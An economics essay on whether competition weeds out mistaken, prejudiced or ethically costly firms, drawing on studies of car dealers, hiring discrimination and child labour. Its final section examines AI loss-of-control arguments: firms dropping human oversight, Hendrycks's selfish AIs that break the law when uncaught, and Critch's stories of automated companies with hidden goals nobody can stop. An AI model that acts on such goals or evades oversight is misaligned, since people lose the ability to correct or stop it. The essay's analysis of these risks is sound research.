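The best recent evidence on mistakes comes from American car dealers. Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, followed 4,170 independent dealerships that sold one manufacturer's vehicles from 2017 to 2019. Each year, the dealers could join a bonus programme under one of two contracts. One cost $40,000 a year, and the other cost $20,000 but paid smaller bonuses.

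In 2018 and 2019, the expensive contract doubled both the fee and the bonuses, so it doubled the profit or loss from the cheap one. A dealer should therefore have taken the expensive contract if it expected to make money from the programme, and stayed out if it expected to lose money. The cheap contract was never the most profitable choice, though a dealer who disliked risk might have preferred it.

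The 2,482 dealers who joined received an average of $298,265 a year in bonuses. Huffman and colleagues used each dealer's actual sales to calculate what the other options would have paid. In 20 per cent of dealer-years (one dealer's choice for one year), another option would have paid more, by an average of $18,453. Most of these dealers were too cautious. In 12 per cent of all dealer-years, the dealer chose the cheap contract when the expensive one would have been best, and in another 7 per cent the dealer should have stayed out.

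These figures compare realized profits, so they include some sensible choices that turned out badly. But bad luck is unlikely to explain the largest losses. Some dealers lost between $50,000 and $60,000 by taking the cheap contract. To justify that choice, the typical dealer in this group would have had to expect sales to fall by more than 27 per cent. Falls that large occurred in only about 5 per cent of dealer-years.

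The average mistake, $18,453, was small for a business of this size. Manufacturers' bonuses typically provide 15 to 20 per cent of a dealership's gross profit, so the mistake would be about 1 per cent of that profit for the average participant. It was probably a larger share for the dealers who made mistakes, because the largest dealers rarely made them. Even so, most dealers could keep making such mistakes for years.

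### Correction or removal?

Huffman and colleagues measured competition by how much a few large dealerships dominated sales in each local television market. This measure appears to leave out dealers who sold other makes. In the most competitive quarter of dealer-years, 17 per cent of choices were still mistakes, and these mistakes cost almost as much as the average mistake in the whole sample.

The researchers also compared the same dealers at times when they faced more or less competition. One set of estimates implies that dealers would choose badly about 16 per cent of the time under perfect competition and about a third of the time under monopoly. The prediction for perfect competition depends on the measure of concentration, and one of the eight main estimates is compatible with no mistakes.

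When Huffman and colleagues excluded the 461 dealerships that left the market during the study, the estimated difference between monopoly and perfect competition rose slightly, from 17.6 to 18.4 percentage points. It should have fallen if competition reduced mistakes by removing careless dealers. Competition therefore seems to have worked mainly by getting dealerships to adjust, perhaps by making managers pay more attention. The paper cites Backus (2020), who similarly found that competition raised productivity in the ready-mixed concrete industry mainly by changing what happened inside firms.

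Dealers also left no more often in competitive markets than in concentrated ones. But neither test measures whether the dealers who made mistakes were more likely to leave. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests they were. Dealers who left during the study had chosen badly in about 40 per cent of their years in the programme, compared with 19 per cent for those who stayed. However, failure may have caused many of these mistakes, because a dealer whose sales are collapsing will miss the bonus targets, and paying the fee will look like a mistake in hindsight.

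Among all participants, the mistake rate fell from 20 per cent in 2018 to 16 per cent in 2019, under contracts with the same structure. Even if the mistakes contributed to the closures, closures could explain only a small part of that fall, because leaving out every dealer who closed lowers the overall mistake rate only from about 20 to 19 per cent. Some of the fall may also have come from changes in sales.

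Huffman and colleagues acknowledge that three years is too short to rule out slow selection. But new dealerships would work against selection, because those that opened during the study chose badly 33 per cent of the time.

### Employers who pay for prejudice

Researchers have most often studied costly preferences in the case of hiring discrimination, an example Friedman also used. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Becker proposed that a prejudiced employer acts as if workers from the disliked group cost more than their wage. If women earn w, an employer prejudiced against them treats the cost of hiring a woman as w + d, where d measures the strength of the prejudice.

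Suppose men earn $100 a day and equally productive women earn $90. An employer with a d of $5 treats a woman as costing $95 and hires women. An employer with a d of $20 treats her as costing $110 and hires men. If the second employer has ten workers, prejudice costs the firm $100 a day. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1973 that only the least discriminatory employers would survive in a perfectly competitive market.

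The cost of prejudice depends on the wage gap, which competition may close. As unprejudiced employers expand, they hire more women and drive up women's wages. If those wages reach $100, an employer who hires only men gives up no profit, and selection no longer works against prejudiced employers.

### Austrian start-ups

Weber and Zulehner (2010) tested Becker's theory in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, using 29,935 firms that started up in Austria between 1978 and 2003. Social security records showed whom each firm employed and when it closed, but not its profits or its owner's opinions. The researchers therefore treated a low share of women relative to the industry average as a sign of prejudice.

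The quarter of firms with the lowest shares of women closed at a rate about 20 per cent higher than firms with a median share. Firms with unusually many women lasted no longer than those with a median share. Weber and Zulehner estimated that the higher rate meant closing about 18 months earlier, but this figure is approximate because it relies on the 6.25 years for which they could follow the median firm. At a constant risk of closure, a 20 per cent higher rate would shorten a median life of 6.25 years by about a year. But most of the firms were still open when their records ended, so the median life was longer than 6.25 years and the difference in months could be larger.

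Selection at this rate is slow. The records imply that about 3 per cent of the firms closed each year. If the firms with the fewest women kept closing at a rate 20 per cent higher than the others, closures alone would take nearly 150 years to halve their share of the original group. Many other firms disappeared from the records without a confirmed closure, and counting them all as closures would reduce this to just over 70 years. Differences in growth could speed this up, while new prejudiced employers would slow it.

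Weber and Zulehner (2014) report that prejudiced firms disappeared faster in more competitive industries, as the selection argument predicts.

The share of women is an imperfect measure of prejudice, especially in small firms. If half of all applicants are women and an employer hires five people at random, there is a 19 per cent chance that at most one will be a woman. If the employer hires 15, the chance that at most three will be women is less than 2 per cent. Weber and Zulehner found that having few women was more strongly related to early closure among larger firms, where a low share is less likely to be an accident. This makes prejudice a more plausible explanation for the relationship.

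The study also found that, among firms that survived for five years, those that had started with the smallest share of women increased that share the most. Weber and Zulehner took this as evidence that employers had learned from experience. Chance probably explains part of the increase, because a firm that happens to hire few women at first will tend to move towards the average as it hires more people, even if its owner learns nothing.

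### Employers in New York

Devah Pager, a sociologist at Harvard, measured discrimination more directly. In 2004, she and her colleagues sent teams of young men to apply for jobs in New York City. Each team had one white, one Latino and one Black applicant, with similar manners and equivalent fictitious résumés. White applicants received a callback or job offer 31 per cent of the time, Latino applicants 25 per cent and Black applicants 15 per cent.

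In *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, Pager (2016) then looked up 139 of the employers in a business database. The audit had found evidence of discrimination against the Black applicant at 33 of them. By 2010, 36 per cent of these 33 had gone out of business, compared with 17 per cent of the others.

The difference is large, but it comes from very few firms. The percentages correspond to 12 closures among the 33 employers who had discriminated and 18 among the other 106. At the other employers' rate, about six of the 33 would have closed, so the result depends on roughly six extra closures. The odds of closing were 2.8 times as high for the employers who had discriminated, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 to 6.7. The estimate changed little when Pager allowed for differences in size, sales or industry.

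One visit by three applicants also can't reliably identify a prejudiced employer. Some employers may have preferred another applicant for reasons unrelated to race. Others called nobody back and so counted as not discriminating, even if they would have discriminated when filling a vacancy.

If the two groups had kept closing at these rates, and no new firms had entered, the discriminating employers' share would have halved in about 19 years. That is much faster than in Austria, but the six years included the 2008 financial crisis. Pager chose the period partly because a recession may remove inefficient firms that would survive in normal times. A recession may also close well-run firms that are short of cash.

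### Bad management as a rival explanation

Discrimination may not have caused the closures in either study. Managers who reject good applicants may also choose bad locations, borrow too much or ignore their accounts. Pager concluded that discrimination predicted failure but might not have caused it because, for example, employers who hire on "gut feeling" may make other decisions the same way.

Weber and Zulehner tried to separate the two explanations using the share of women among all recent hires in a firm's industry and region. This share affects how many women a firm is likely to employ, but has little to do with its own manager's ability. The estimates still suggested that firms with fewer women closed earlier, but they were much less precise. This makes it less likely that bad management explains the whole pattern, though it could still explain much of it.

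Selection also requires less profitable firms to grow more slowly, and they may not. Pager describes a 2002 study by Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, who found that American manufacturing plants with more women were more profitable, especially when the plants had market power. Over five years, however, plants with fewer women did not grow more slowly or change owners more often. The researchers could not tell whether selection was absent or just too slow to appear in that time.

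Discrimination may cost employers money, but it has not prevented some of them from becoming very large. In *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) report sending more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to large companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination.

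### Prejudice or mistaken beliefs?

Employers may also discriminate because they are wrong about how productive a group of workers is. Experience can correct this mistake without any firm closing.

Dodini and Willén (2025), in *The Power to Discriminate*, studied workers in Norway who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and firm closures between 2008 and 2012. They compared immigrants from non-Western countries with native Norwegians and Western immigrants who had held the same job at the same firm for the same pay. Where a few employers dominated the local market for an occupation, the non-Western immigrants were less likely to find work and earned less when they did. These gaps were small in competitive labour markets.

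The gaps in concentrated markets disappeared within five years. Dodini and Willén found that the earnings gap also closed between workers hired by the same new firm. Managers who had recently worked with non-Western immigrants were also less likely to discriminate. These results suggest that employers had mostly held mistaken beliefs, which changed as they got to know the workers. A dislike of immigrants would have been less likely to fade so quickly.

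After accounting for competition between employers, Dodini and Willén found no separate effect of a firm's power in the market for its products. This does not fit the usual argument that protected profits let owners indulge their prejudices, since such power should help an owner pay for a costly preference. However, it does not let the owner pay workers less when other employers are competing to hire them.

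American evidence gives prejudice a larger role. Maloney and Neumark (2025), in *Does the Gender Wage Gap Actually Reflect Taste Discrimination Against Women?*, found that misogyny helped predict the wage gap. They found that the data did not fit Becker's model but did fit models in which workers have to search for jobs and even a few prejudiced employers can lower women's pay. In these models, competition could remove most prejudiced employers without closing the gap.

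Poor results can also lead an organization to stop discriminating. Posmanick (2025), in *Remembering the (College Football) Titans*, studied college football teams in the American South in the 1960s and 1970s. Teams with worse records tended to integrate sooner than successful ones, probably because they needed talented players. Like the car dealers, these weaker teams changed what they did instead of disappearing.

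### When customers want discrimination

Competition can also hurt firms that refuse to discriminate. In *Competition and Consumer Discrimination*, Jones, Logan and colleagues (2025) studied American businesses in three industries in the decades before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Some white customers did not want to use the same businesses as Black customers and could go elsewhere.

As the number of Black customers grew relative to white customers, more businesses began to serve everyone, but mainly in the least competitive markets, where white customers had fewer alternatives. Friedman had made an exception for prejudices that customers shared. Here those prejudices reversed the usual effect of competition, so an owner who wanted to serve everyone on principle was safer with few rivals.

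## How can a firm with costly ethical commitments stay in business?

Some economists think competition threatens ethical commitments in general, not only an owner's wish to serve every customer. Baumol and Batey Blackman (1992), in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue*, argue that competitive firms find it very difficult to behave in socially desirable ways. A table-making workshop can pay for a principle out of profit when tables sell for $50, but not when free entry has lowered the price to $42.

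### Competition instead of greed

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, discusses five practices that people often blame on greed: child labour, bribery, very high executive pay, manipulated company accounts and commercial activities at universities. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct and treat it as a normal good, one that people buy more of as their incomes rise. When rivals cut their costs by behaving badly, prices fall, which lowers owners' incomes and therefore their demand for ethical conduct.

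Suppose a workshop could save $3 a table by employing children. At a price of $50 a table, an owner who refuses earns $28 a day instead of $40. If rivals employ children and the price falls to $47, the owner earns $16 by refusing and $28 by employing children too. Refusing costs $12 a day in both cases, but an owner who would give up $12 when that leaves $28 may not do so when it leaves only $16. If new firms then enter and bring the price down to $39, the lowest average cost with child labour, a workshop that employs only adults loses at least $9 a day.

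Bribery spreads in the same way if it lowers costs. An importer who pays an official $20 to overlook a $100 tariff can undercut honest rivals, and neither party has a reason to report the bribe. If an official demands $20 from a firm on top of the $100 fee for a permit, the bribe raises the firm's costs and gives it a reason to complain. Shleifer thinks this second kind of bribery is common partly because officials compete for jobs. Where senior officials sell positions, the people who can collect the most in bribes can pay the most for a position.

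These arguments describe how competition could spread bad conduct, but Shleifer does not measure how much it does. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, point out that competition can also make a principle cheaper to keep. At a price of $42, an owner who refuses to employ children breaks even and gives up $9 a day. At $40, an owner who closes the workshop gives up only the $3 a day it would earn with child labour. At $39, the owner gives up nothing. This is a good reply to the claim that competition corrupts owners, but the lower cost doesn't help ethical firms survive, because the owner keeps the principle by closing the workshop.

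Owners may also tell themselves that if they don't do something harmful, somebody else will. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, found that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions. A later version, *Morality of Markets* (2023), notes that the excuse assumes buyers benefit from the unethical conduct, as they do when caging animals makes meat cheaper.

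Shleifer himself expected competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through law enforcement. He also thought that people's ideas of what is ethical become less tribal as they grow richer. Some evidence on child labour fits this view. In *International Trade and Child Labor*, Edmonds and Pavcnik found that countries that are 1 per cent more open to trade typically have about 0.7 per cent less child labour. This may be because countries that trade more also tend to be richer.

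Growth comes too slowly to be much help to a firm whose rivals cut their prices this year. Shleifer similarly thought public opinion would change too slowly to save a shoe factory that refused to hire children.

### Customers who pay more

Customers can cover the cost of a commitment by paying a higher price. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) used laboratory markets in Switzerland and China to test whether customers would do this. An earlier version with the same title (Bartling and Weber, 2013) gives details of the Swiss experiment.

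In each of 24 rounds, six sellers offered one product apiece to five buyers. The product was worth 50 points to a buyer. A seller could make a harmful version at no cost, but its sale took 60 points from an uninvolved person. A harmless version cost 10 points to make. If all the buyers and sellers cared only about their own earnings, they would trade only the harmful version.

Of the products that people bought, 44 per cent were harmless. With eight sellers instead of six, prices fell and the harmless share was 54 per cent, though the difference in share could be due to chance. More competition did not reduce responsible buying, perhaps because lower prices left buyers with more to spend on it. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records one successful replication.

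For a firm's survival, the price difference matters more than the market share. Buyers paid 2.7 points more for the harmless product in the first six rounds and 4.8 points more in the last six, but it cost 10 points more to make. By the end, sellers therefore earned about five points less from each harmless sale than from each harmful one. They could afford this because no seller in the experiment could go bankrupt or expand. In a market where the price of the harmful product has fallen to its cost, a firm that sells the harmless one needs buyers to pay the whole extra cost.

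Buyers also have to know what they are buying. When they could pay one point to find out which products were harmless, they did so only 42 per cent of the time.

Willingness to pay also varies between places. Bartling told Le Goff, in *Sustainable Consumption*, that the harmless product's share was only 15 to 20 per cent in China. It rose to nearly 50 per cent when participants discussed beforehand what conduct was acceptable. According to idw, a German science news service, such discussions had no effect if people could avoid them.

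In another experiment, described in *Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?*, Bartling, Valero and Weber tested Shleifer's idea about income by giving some buyers more money after the first ten rounds. Richer buyers chose less harmful products, but the effect was clear only when the increase was very large, roughly comparable to the growth in China's income per person from 2006 to 2017. Sellers also kept part of the extra money by raising their profit margins on responsible products. Bartling, Valero and Weber mention an experiment by Jana Friedrichsen, with only 37 buyers, that found the opposite. Richer buyers in that experiment chose the responsible product 10 per cent of the time, and poorer ones 18 per cent.

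A firm can keep a costly ethical commitment even if only some customers care about it. Davies, in *Abstinence from Child Labor and Profit Seeking*, modelled two firms that compete on price for customers who differ in how much they dislike child labour. If one firm avoids child labour and the other does not, both earn more, because they no longer sell the same thing to the same people. But the number of customers who care enough limits how far a commitment funded this way can spread. The ethical firm may also prefer its rival to keep using child labour, which Davies offers as an explanation of why firms that avoid child labour do not support banning imports made with it.

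### Workers who stay

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell, asked in a 1996 essay whether socially responsible firms can survive under competition. His later blog post, *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy*, argues that their advantage in recruiting is probably the most important way they overcome higher costs. Most people would like to leave work feeling they had done something valuable, or at least no harm. A firm that can credibly offer this can hire better people for the same pay, or equally good people for less.

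Suppose a workshop uses wood from a well-managed forest, which adds $3 to the cost of each table. If it makes three tables a day, 250 days a year, the wood adds $2,250 to its annual costs. Three workers could cover this by each accepting $3 a day less. Instead of taking less pay, they might stay longer. If one worker leaves each year and each departure costs the workshop $3,000 in training and lost output, halving the number of departures would save $1,500 a year, two thirds of the added cost of the wood.

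Some evidence suggests that responsible firms have more productive workers. *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive Competition?* examines companies that match their employees' gifts to charity. These companies had higher labour productivity and were more likely to appear on a list of the 100 best companies to work for. The paper suggests that employees who care about charity may be more productive, or may value working together. If so, matching schemes can raise more for charity without reducing investors' profits.

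That case is encouraging but fairly easy, because the employees choose the charities and see the company's contribution. Workers may not care about a commitment that protects strangers, or may not know whether the firm keeps it. The saving also depends on how many people the firm employs. A workshop that replaced two of its three workers with machines would still pay $2,250 more for wood, but would have only one worker who might accept less pay.

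### Trading partners who trust the firm

Frank also argues that honest people and firms prosper because others want to deal with them. *CSR & Commitment Problems* (2018), a University at Buffalo reading guide to his 1996 essay, explains that he compares social responsibility to cooperating in a commitment problem, where people do better if they can convince others that they will not take advantage later.

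For example, suppose a workshop orders wood in unusual sizes for $5,000. The wood is worth $6,000 to the workshop, costs the sawmill $4,000 to cut and would sell for only $3,000 to anyone else. Once the sawmill has cut it, a ruthless workshop owner could refuse to pay more than $3,000. A sawmill that expects this will turn down the order, and the owner will gain nothing. An owner the sawmill trusts will pay the full $5,000 and gain $1,000. The owner gains here because a partner is willing to cooperate, whereas the sawmills that offered their managers bonuses gained because their commitments made rivals retreat.

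This works only if partners can recognize an honest owner. Frank asks readers to imagine losing an envelope containing $10,000 in cash, with their name and address on it. Most people say they can think of someone, not a relative, who would certainly return it. They could not have learned this by watching the person in the same situation, so they must believe they can judge character. Frank thinks other evidence supports this belief, though people's confidence alone does not show that it is right. It is probably harder to judge a large company, whose managers may leave before it has to keep its promises.

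Trust also makes keeping a promise profitable mainly when the promise is to the people whose trust the firm needs. The sawmill benefits if the owner pays debts, but not if the owner refuses to pollute a river. That refusal would help the owner's business only if the sawmill took it as a sign that the owner would also be honest about money.

### Owners who accept less

If nobody else will pay for a firm's ethical commitments, its owners can. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens* (Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor, 2008) distinguishes whether managers' legal duties to shareholders allow them to sacrifice profit from whether they can keep doing so under competition. Hart and Zingales mostly address what managers should do, and conclude that they should follow shareholders' wishes, including ethical ones. Many shareholders already pay extra for things like fair-trade coffee.

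It is often cheaper for a company to avoid harm than for its shareholders to undo it. In one of their examples, a company can make $150 and cause $60 of pollution, or make $100 and cause none. If the company pollutes, shareholders may have no way to clean up the damage with the extra $50. They would vote for the clean choice if they counted a dollar of harm to others as more than five sixths of a dollar of profit, which is a lot to ask. If the pollution did $200 of damage instead, a weight of just over a quarter would be enough. Owners who are only moderately concerned about others may therefore still fund a commitment that prevents great harm at low cost.

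Takeovers can override owners who accept lower profits for ethical reasons. Suppose a clean company is worth $100 and a buyer who cares only about money offers $120 for it. The buyer announces that if the bid succeeds, anyone who has not sold will get only $110. Each small shareholder knows that one decision will hardly affect the outcome, so each does best to sell, even if most would have voted against the bid. The buyer then pollutes, which raises the company's value to $150, and gains $30. Nobody has a similar incentive to pay $150 for a polluting company and turn it into a clean one worth $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They add that court rulings and takeover defences have made such bids much harder in the United States, and propose that shareholders vote on ethical questions.

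The model also implies that the cost may fall on people who no longer own the company. Investors pay $100 for the clean company and $150 for the polluting one, so a founder who commits the company to being clean before selling it loses $50. Later shareholders receive lower profits, but they also pay less for their shares, so they earn an ordinary return. This fits the research that Scholtens (2015) reviews, in which many studies found no significant difference in returns between socially responsible and conventional investments.

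But a low share price does not make growth profitable. Suppose a second factory would cost $120 to build and bring in $150 if it polluted or $100 if it did not. A clean company could build it only if somebody was willing to lose $20. A company can therefore keep its commitment for a long time and still lose market share.

### Foundations as owners

Founders who worry about what later owners will do can give their company to a foundation. The Danish brewer Carlsberg has such an owner. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012. These foundations are non-profits whose main goal is usually to preserve the company. They have no shareholders who can demand dividends or sell to a hostile bidder.

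The foundation-owned companies survived longer than others, closing or merging at a rate of 1.5 per cent compared with 2.8 per cent. The difference remained when the researchers compared only large companies, but they could not confirm it when they compared foundation-owned companies with family-owned ones. Founders may also be more likely to set up a foundation for a company that is already doing well, which would make foundation ownership look safer than it is. Thomsen and colleagues disclosed in a *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations had helped to pay for the research.

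Equity financed 52 per cent of the assets of foundation-owned companies, compared with 42 per cent at other companies. As in Dutta and Radner's model, companies that keep more money in reserve can survive larger losses. The study therefore shows that companies can last without owners who seek personal profit, but not that ethical conduct helped them last. On conduct itself, IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies outperformed conventional ones on sustainability.

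Foundation ownership can also limit growth. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) warns that foundation-owned companies may run short of capital if they cannot sell shares to the public, and that their boards have weaker reasons to pursue profit. A foundation can protect a firm's ethical commitments from a takeover, but customers can still buy from a cheaper rival.

### Making rivals bear the same cost

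A law can remove the disadvantage by imposing the same cost on every firm. If one workshop uses the better wood when tables sell for $42, it loses $9 a day. If the law requires all workshops to use it, some will close, and the price will rise to $45, where the rest break even. Customers then pay for the wood whether or not they care about forests. The Civil Rights Act similarly helped owners who wanted to serve everyone, because prejudiced customers could no longer switch to a rival that was legally allowed to turn Black customers away.

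A tax on the harm firms do to others can have much the same effect. Fleurbaey and Ponthière (2022), in *The stakeholder corporation and social welfare*, compare ordinary firms with firms that try to maximize the combined gains of their customers, workers and other suppliers. They find that firms of the second kind are better for society, but that profit maximization gives ordinary firms a competitive edge. The tax would shrink that edge where it came from causing harm. Baumol and Batey Blackman likewise looked to pricing devices to "aid the invisible hand".

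The law helps only if it applies to the firm's rivals too. If foreign workshops can keep selling tables made from cheap wood at $42, each domestic workshop loses $9 a day, as the single principled owner did. Shleifer also expected governments with weak enforcement powers to fail when they fight cost-cutting practices, because firms that break the law can undercut those that obey it.

### Who covers the cost?

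Under the selection argument, a commitment's survival depends mainly on who covers its cost. Some commitments pay for themselves. If customers pay $3 more for a table made from better wood, or if workers and suppliers save the workshop $9 a day, the net cost is zero. A profit maximizer would be equally willing to use the wood, so there is no reason to expect competition to eliminate the commitment. Competition may even encourage such commitments. Flammer (2015) quotes the head of Seventh Generation, a maker of household products, as predicting that companies without sustainable practices will perish.

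It is hard to tell how many ethical commitments raise profit. Scholtens cites a review of more than 100 studies that found a positive association between companies' social and financial performance. But if ethical conduct is a normal good, as Shleifer assumes, higher profits will also lead companies to behave more ethically. Flammer adds that managers who think about the long term may both favour responsible policies and choose less competitive industries. The association is therefore weak evidence that responsibility raises profit.

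Other commitments reduce profit, but somebody willingly funds them. At $50 a table, the owner who uses the better wood funds the principle out of profit, earning $16 a day instead of $28. At $42, the same owner would earn $9 a day less than an ordinary return. The workshop can stay open as long as the owner is willing and able to accept the lower return. It may still shrink relative to its rivals, unless a patient owner reinvests enough to keep up.

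The selection argument applies in full only when nobody funds the commitment: customers will not pay more for the tables, workers and suppliers give nothing in exchange, the owner needs an ordinary return, and rivals are free to use cheaper wood. Even then, a workshop with $9,000 in savings could lose $9 a day for 1,000 working days before it had to change its wood or close.

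## How do warnings about losing control to AI use the argument?

Human control is a firm's practice of keeping people able to review, correct or stop its AI systems. It can be a costly commitment, like a workshop's use of better wood. Suppose AI software orders a workshop's materials and sets its prices, and the owner pays someone to approve each decision. Approvals take time and add to the wage bill, so a rival that skips them may be able to sell tables for less. Several prominent warnings about AI predict that firms like this workshop will lose to such rivals, and that people will end up with little influence over the economy.

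### Displacing those who resist

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable. They make six claims, which in short are:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
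3. If the systems came to depend less on people, both kinds of influence would weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when rich companies influence the law.
6. If all this went far enough, people could no longer steer events or even secure what they need to live.

For the economy, the second claim rests on two figures. American consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the national economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI replaced most workers, their wages would fall, and so would their power as consumers.

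The third claim begins with "if". A selection argument supplies one of the main reasons to expect that condition to come true. Kulveit and colleagues write of the pressure to reduce human involvement that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not". A later passage applies the idea to firms:

- A firm that hands decisions to capable AI systems will decide better and faster than one whose people closely oversee them.
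- Firms that decide worse or more slowly lose out to their rivals.
- Firms that keep strict human oversight will therefore give way to firms that do not.

The later passage is more cautious than the summary. It says firms with strict oversight would "likely" be at a significant disadvantage, "potentially" to the point of becoming uncompetitive. This claim is easier to defend, because a firm at a disadvantage can survive as long as somebody covers the shortfall. The passage doesn't estimate the size of the disadvantage.

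Some of their other reasons don't involve selection among firms. Employers have to pay taxes and meet safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which would make firms depend on AI sooner.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees with the warning but thinks it needs one more explicit premise. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he writes that owners will increasingly set up AI systems to act on their own because this is more efficient, and that owners who refuse will lose to those who don't. He added this premise partly in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thought was assuming that people will control every AI system because they will own it.

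### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies selection to the AI systems themselves. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, by which he means that they will behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

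To support the first premise, Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in success and transmission. Hodgson and Knudsen applied much the same conditions to firms. Hendrycks adds that the number of generations matters, not the number of years, and that AI systems could go through many in a short time.

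In this argument, firms are the users who decide which AI systems spread. In a story that Hendrycks calls speculative, people at first check an AI system's work carefully. After months or years without needing to correct it, they stop checking to save money. Companies and countries that resist are "simply outcompeted". Systems with weaker restrictions also do better. A system that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option available to one that never breaks the law, plus others.

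However, having more options is not always an advantage. The sawmill in an earlier example would not cut wood in unusual sizes for a workshop owner who was free to pay less afterwards. Similarly, if customers and suppliers could tell that a firm's AI system would cheat whenever it could get away with it, they might avoid the firm.

Selection among AI systems can also happen without selection among firms. If 60 of 100 workshops replace a cautious AI system with a ruthless one, the ruthless system spreads because those workshops have adjusted, without any workshop closing.

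### A process that nobody steers

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar danger in a set of stories. In the first, software learns to manage companies. Companies that do not use it begin to fall behind, which puts pressure on every company to automate. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another, and within a few years most of them have replaced all their human workers. People enjoy cheap goods, but even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone realizes that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, nobody can stop them.

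In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more business, and stricter countries have to relax theirs or fall behind. Every version ends the same way, which Critch compares to a group walking to a restaurant. The group will probably get there no matter who leads, even if one person wanders off. He concludes that fixing or shutting down one company or AI system may not be enough, because another can take over its part.

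This resembles Alchian's prediction about the travellers from Chicago, which did not depend on knowing who would take which road. Competition explains why companies in the stories automate, but not why people lose control of the AI systems. A fully automated company could produce as cheaply as any other and still do what its shareholders want. To explain the loss of control, Critch supposes that the companies' real goals are hidden in huge networks of numbers, which are hard to understand and which training has tuned for productive business practices.

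Critch also points out that competition can raise standards as well as lower them, and that its effects probably vary by industry.

### Three mechanisms

These warnings often combine three ways in which competition could reduce human control. Suppose an industry has 100 firms of equal size, and in 90 of them people approve the AI systems' decisions. Ten years later, firms with human control produce 40 per cent of the industry's output. The table gives three possible explanations.

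| Mechanism | What happened | What it means for an owner who refuses to give up human control |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Firms with human control shrank or closed | The firm shrinks or closes |
| Copying | Firms with human control saw rivals prosper without it and copied them | The firm can carry on as before |
| Incentives | Each firm found that it would earn more without human control, whatever its rivals did | The firm earns less than it could |

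Firms can adjust by copying others or by responding to incentives. Adjustment can spread a practice much faster than selection can, because no firm has to close. But only selection removes an owner who will not adjust. So if most firms gave up human control within a few years, that would not show that firms must give it up to survive.

The warnings switch readily between mechanisms. In Critch's story, some companies fall behind, which is selection, and this pushes the rest to automate, which is adjustment. Hendrycks writes that companies that resist will be outcompeted, and also that companies with less capable AI designs will copy better ones.

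### Automating whatever rivals do

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) has a model in which only incentives matter. Several identical firms each decide once, at the same time, what share of their jobs to automate. Automating a job saves money, but each further job is harder to automate than the last. Workers who lose their jobs spend less on what the firms sell, and the firms share this loss equally.

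Suppose a worker costs $100 and an AI system that does the same job costs $30, so automating a job saves $70. Each lost job reduces spending on the industry's products by $35. With ten firms, the firm that automates the job loses only $3.50 of this, and its rivals lose the other $31.50. If the cost of fitting AI into the next job rises by $1 for every percentage point of jobs already automated, a firm does best to automate until that cost reaches $66.50, which happens at 66.5 per cent of its jobs. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 loss and stop at 35 per cent.

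In general, the best share for a single firm is

(s − ℓ/N)/k

where s is the saving from automating a job, ℓ is the spending lost, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. The formula applies as long as the result is between 0 and 1. The best share for all the firms together is (s − ℓ)/k, so the gap between the two grows with the number of firms. In the example, a monopolist would automate 35 per cent of jobs, two firms would each automate 52.5 per cent, and a very large number of firms would each automate almost 70 per cent.

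The firms' owners, like the workers, lose from this. At 66.5 per cent, each firm's profit is $1.16 higher per original job than before anyone automated. If they had all stopped at 35 per cent, it would have been $6.13 higher. But a firm that stopped at 35 per cent by itself would be $3.80 per job worse off than before automation, because its rivals' layoffs would still hurt it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this an arms race, but in their basic model a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, which economists call a dominant strategy. A voluntary agreement would therefore fail, since each firm would gain by breaking it. In their model, a tax on automation would work. In the example, a tax of $31.50 per automated job would make each firm stop at 35 per cent.

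No firm grows, shrinks or closes in this model. The firms choose what is most profitable because the model assumes that they maximize profit, but the selection argument is meant to establish that assumption. An owner who cared about something else could stop at 35 per cent and give up about $5 per job. Whether the firm could afford this would depend on how much it earned to begin with.

The model also concerns jobs rather than human control. A firm could automate nearly every job and still keep a few people who can stop its AI systems, or it could employ thousands of people who have no say over what those systems do.

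### When checking costs too much

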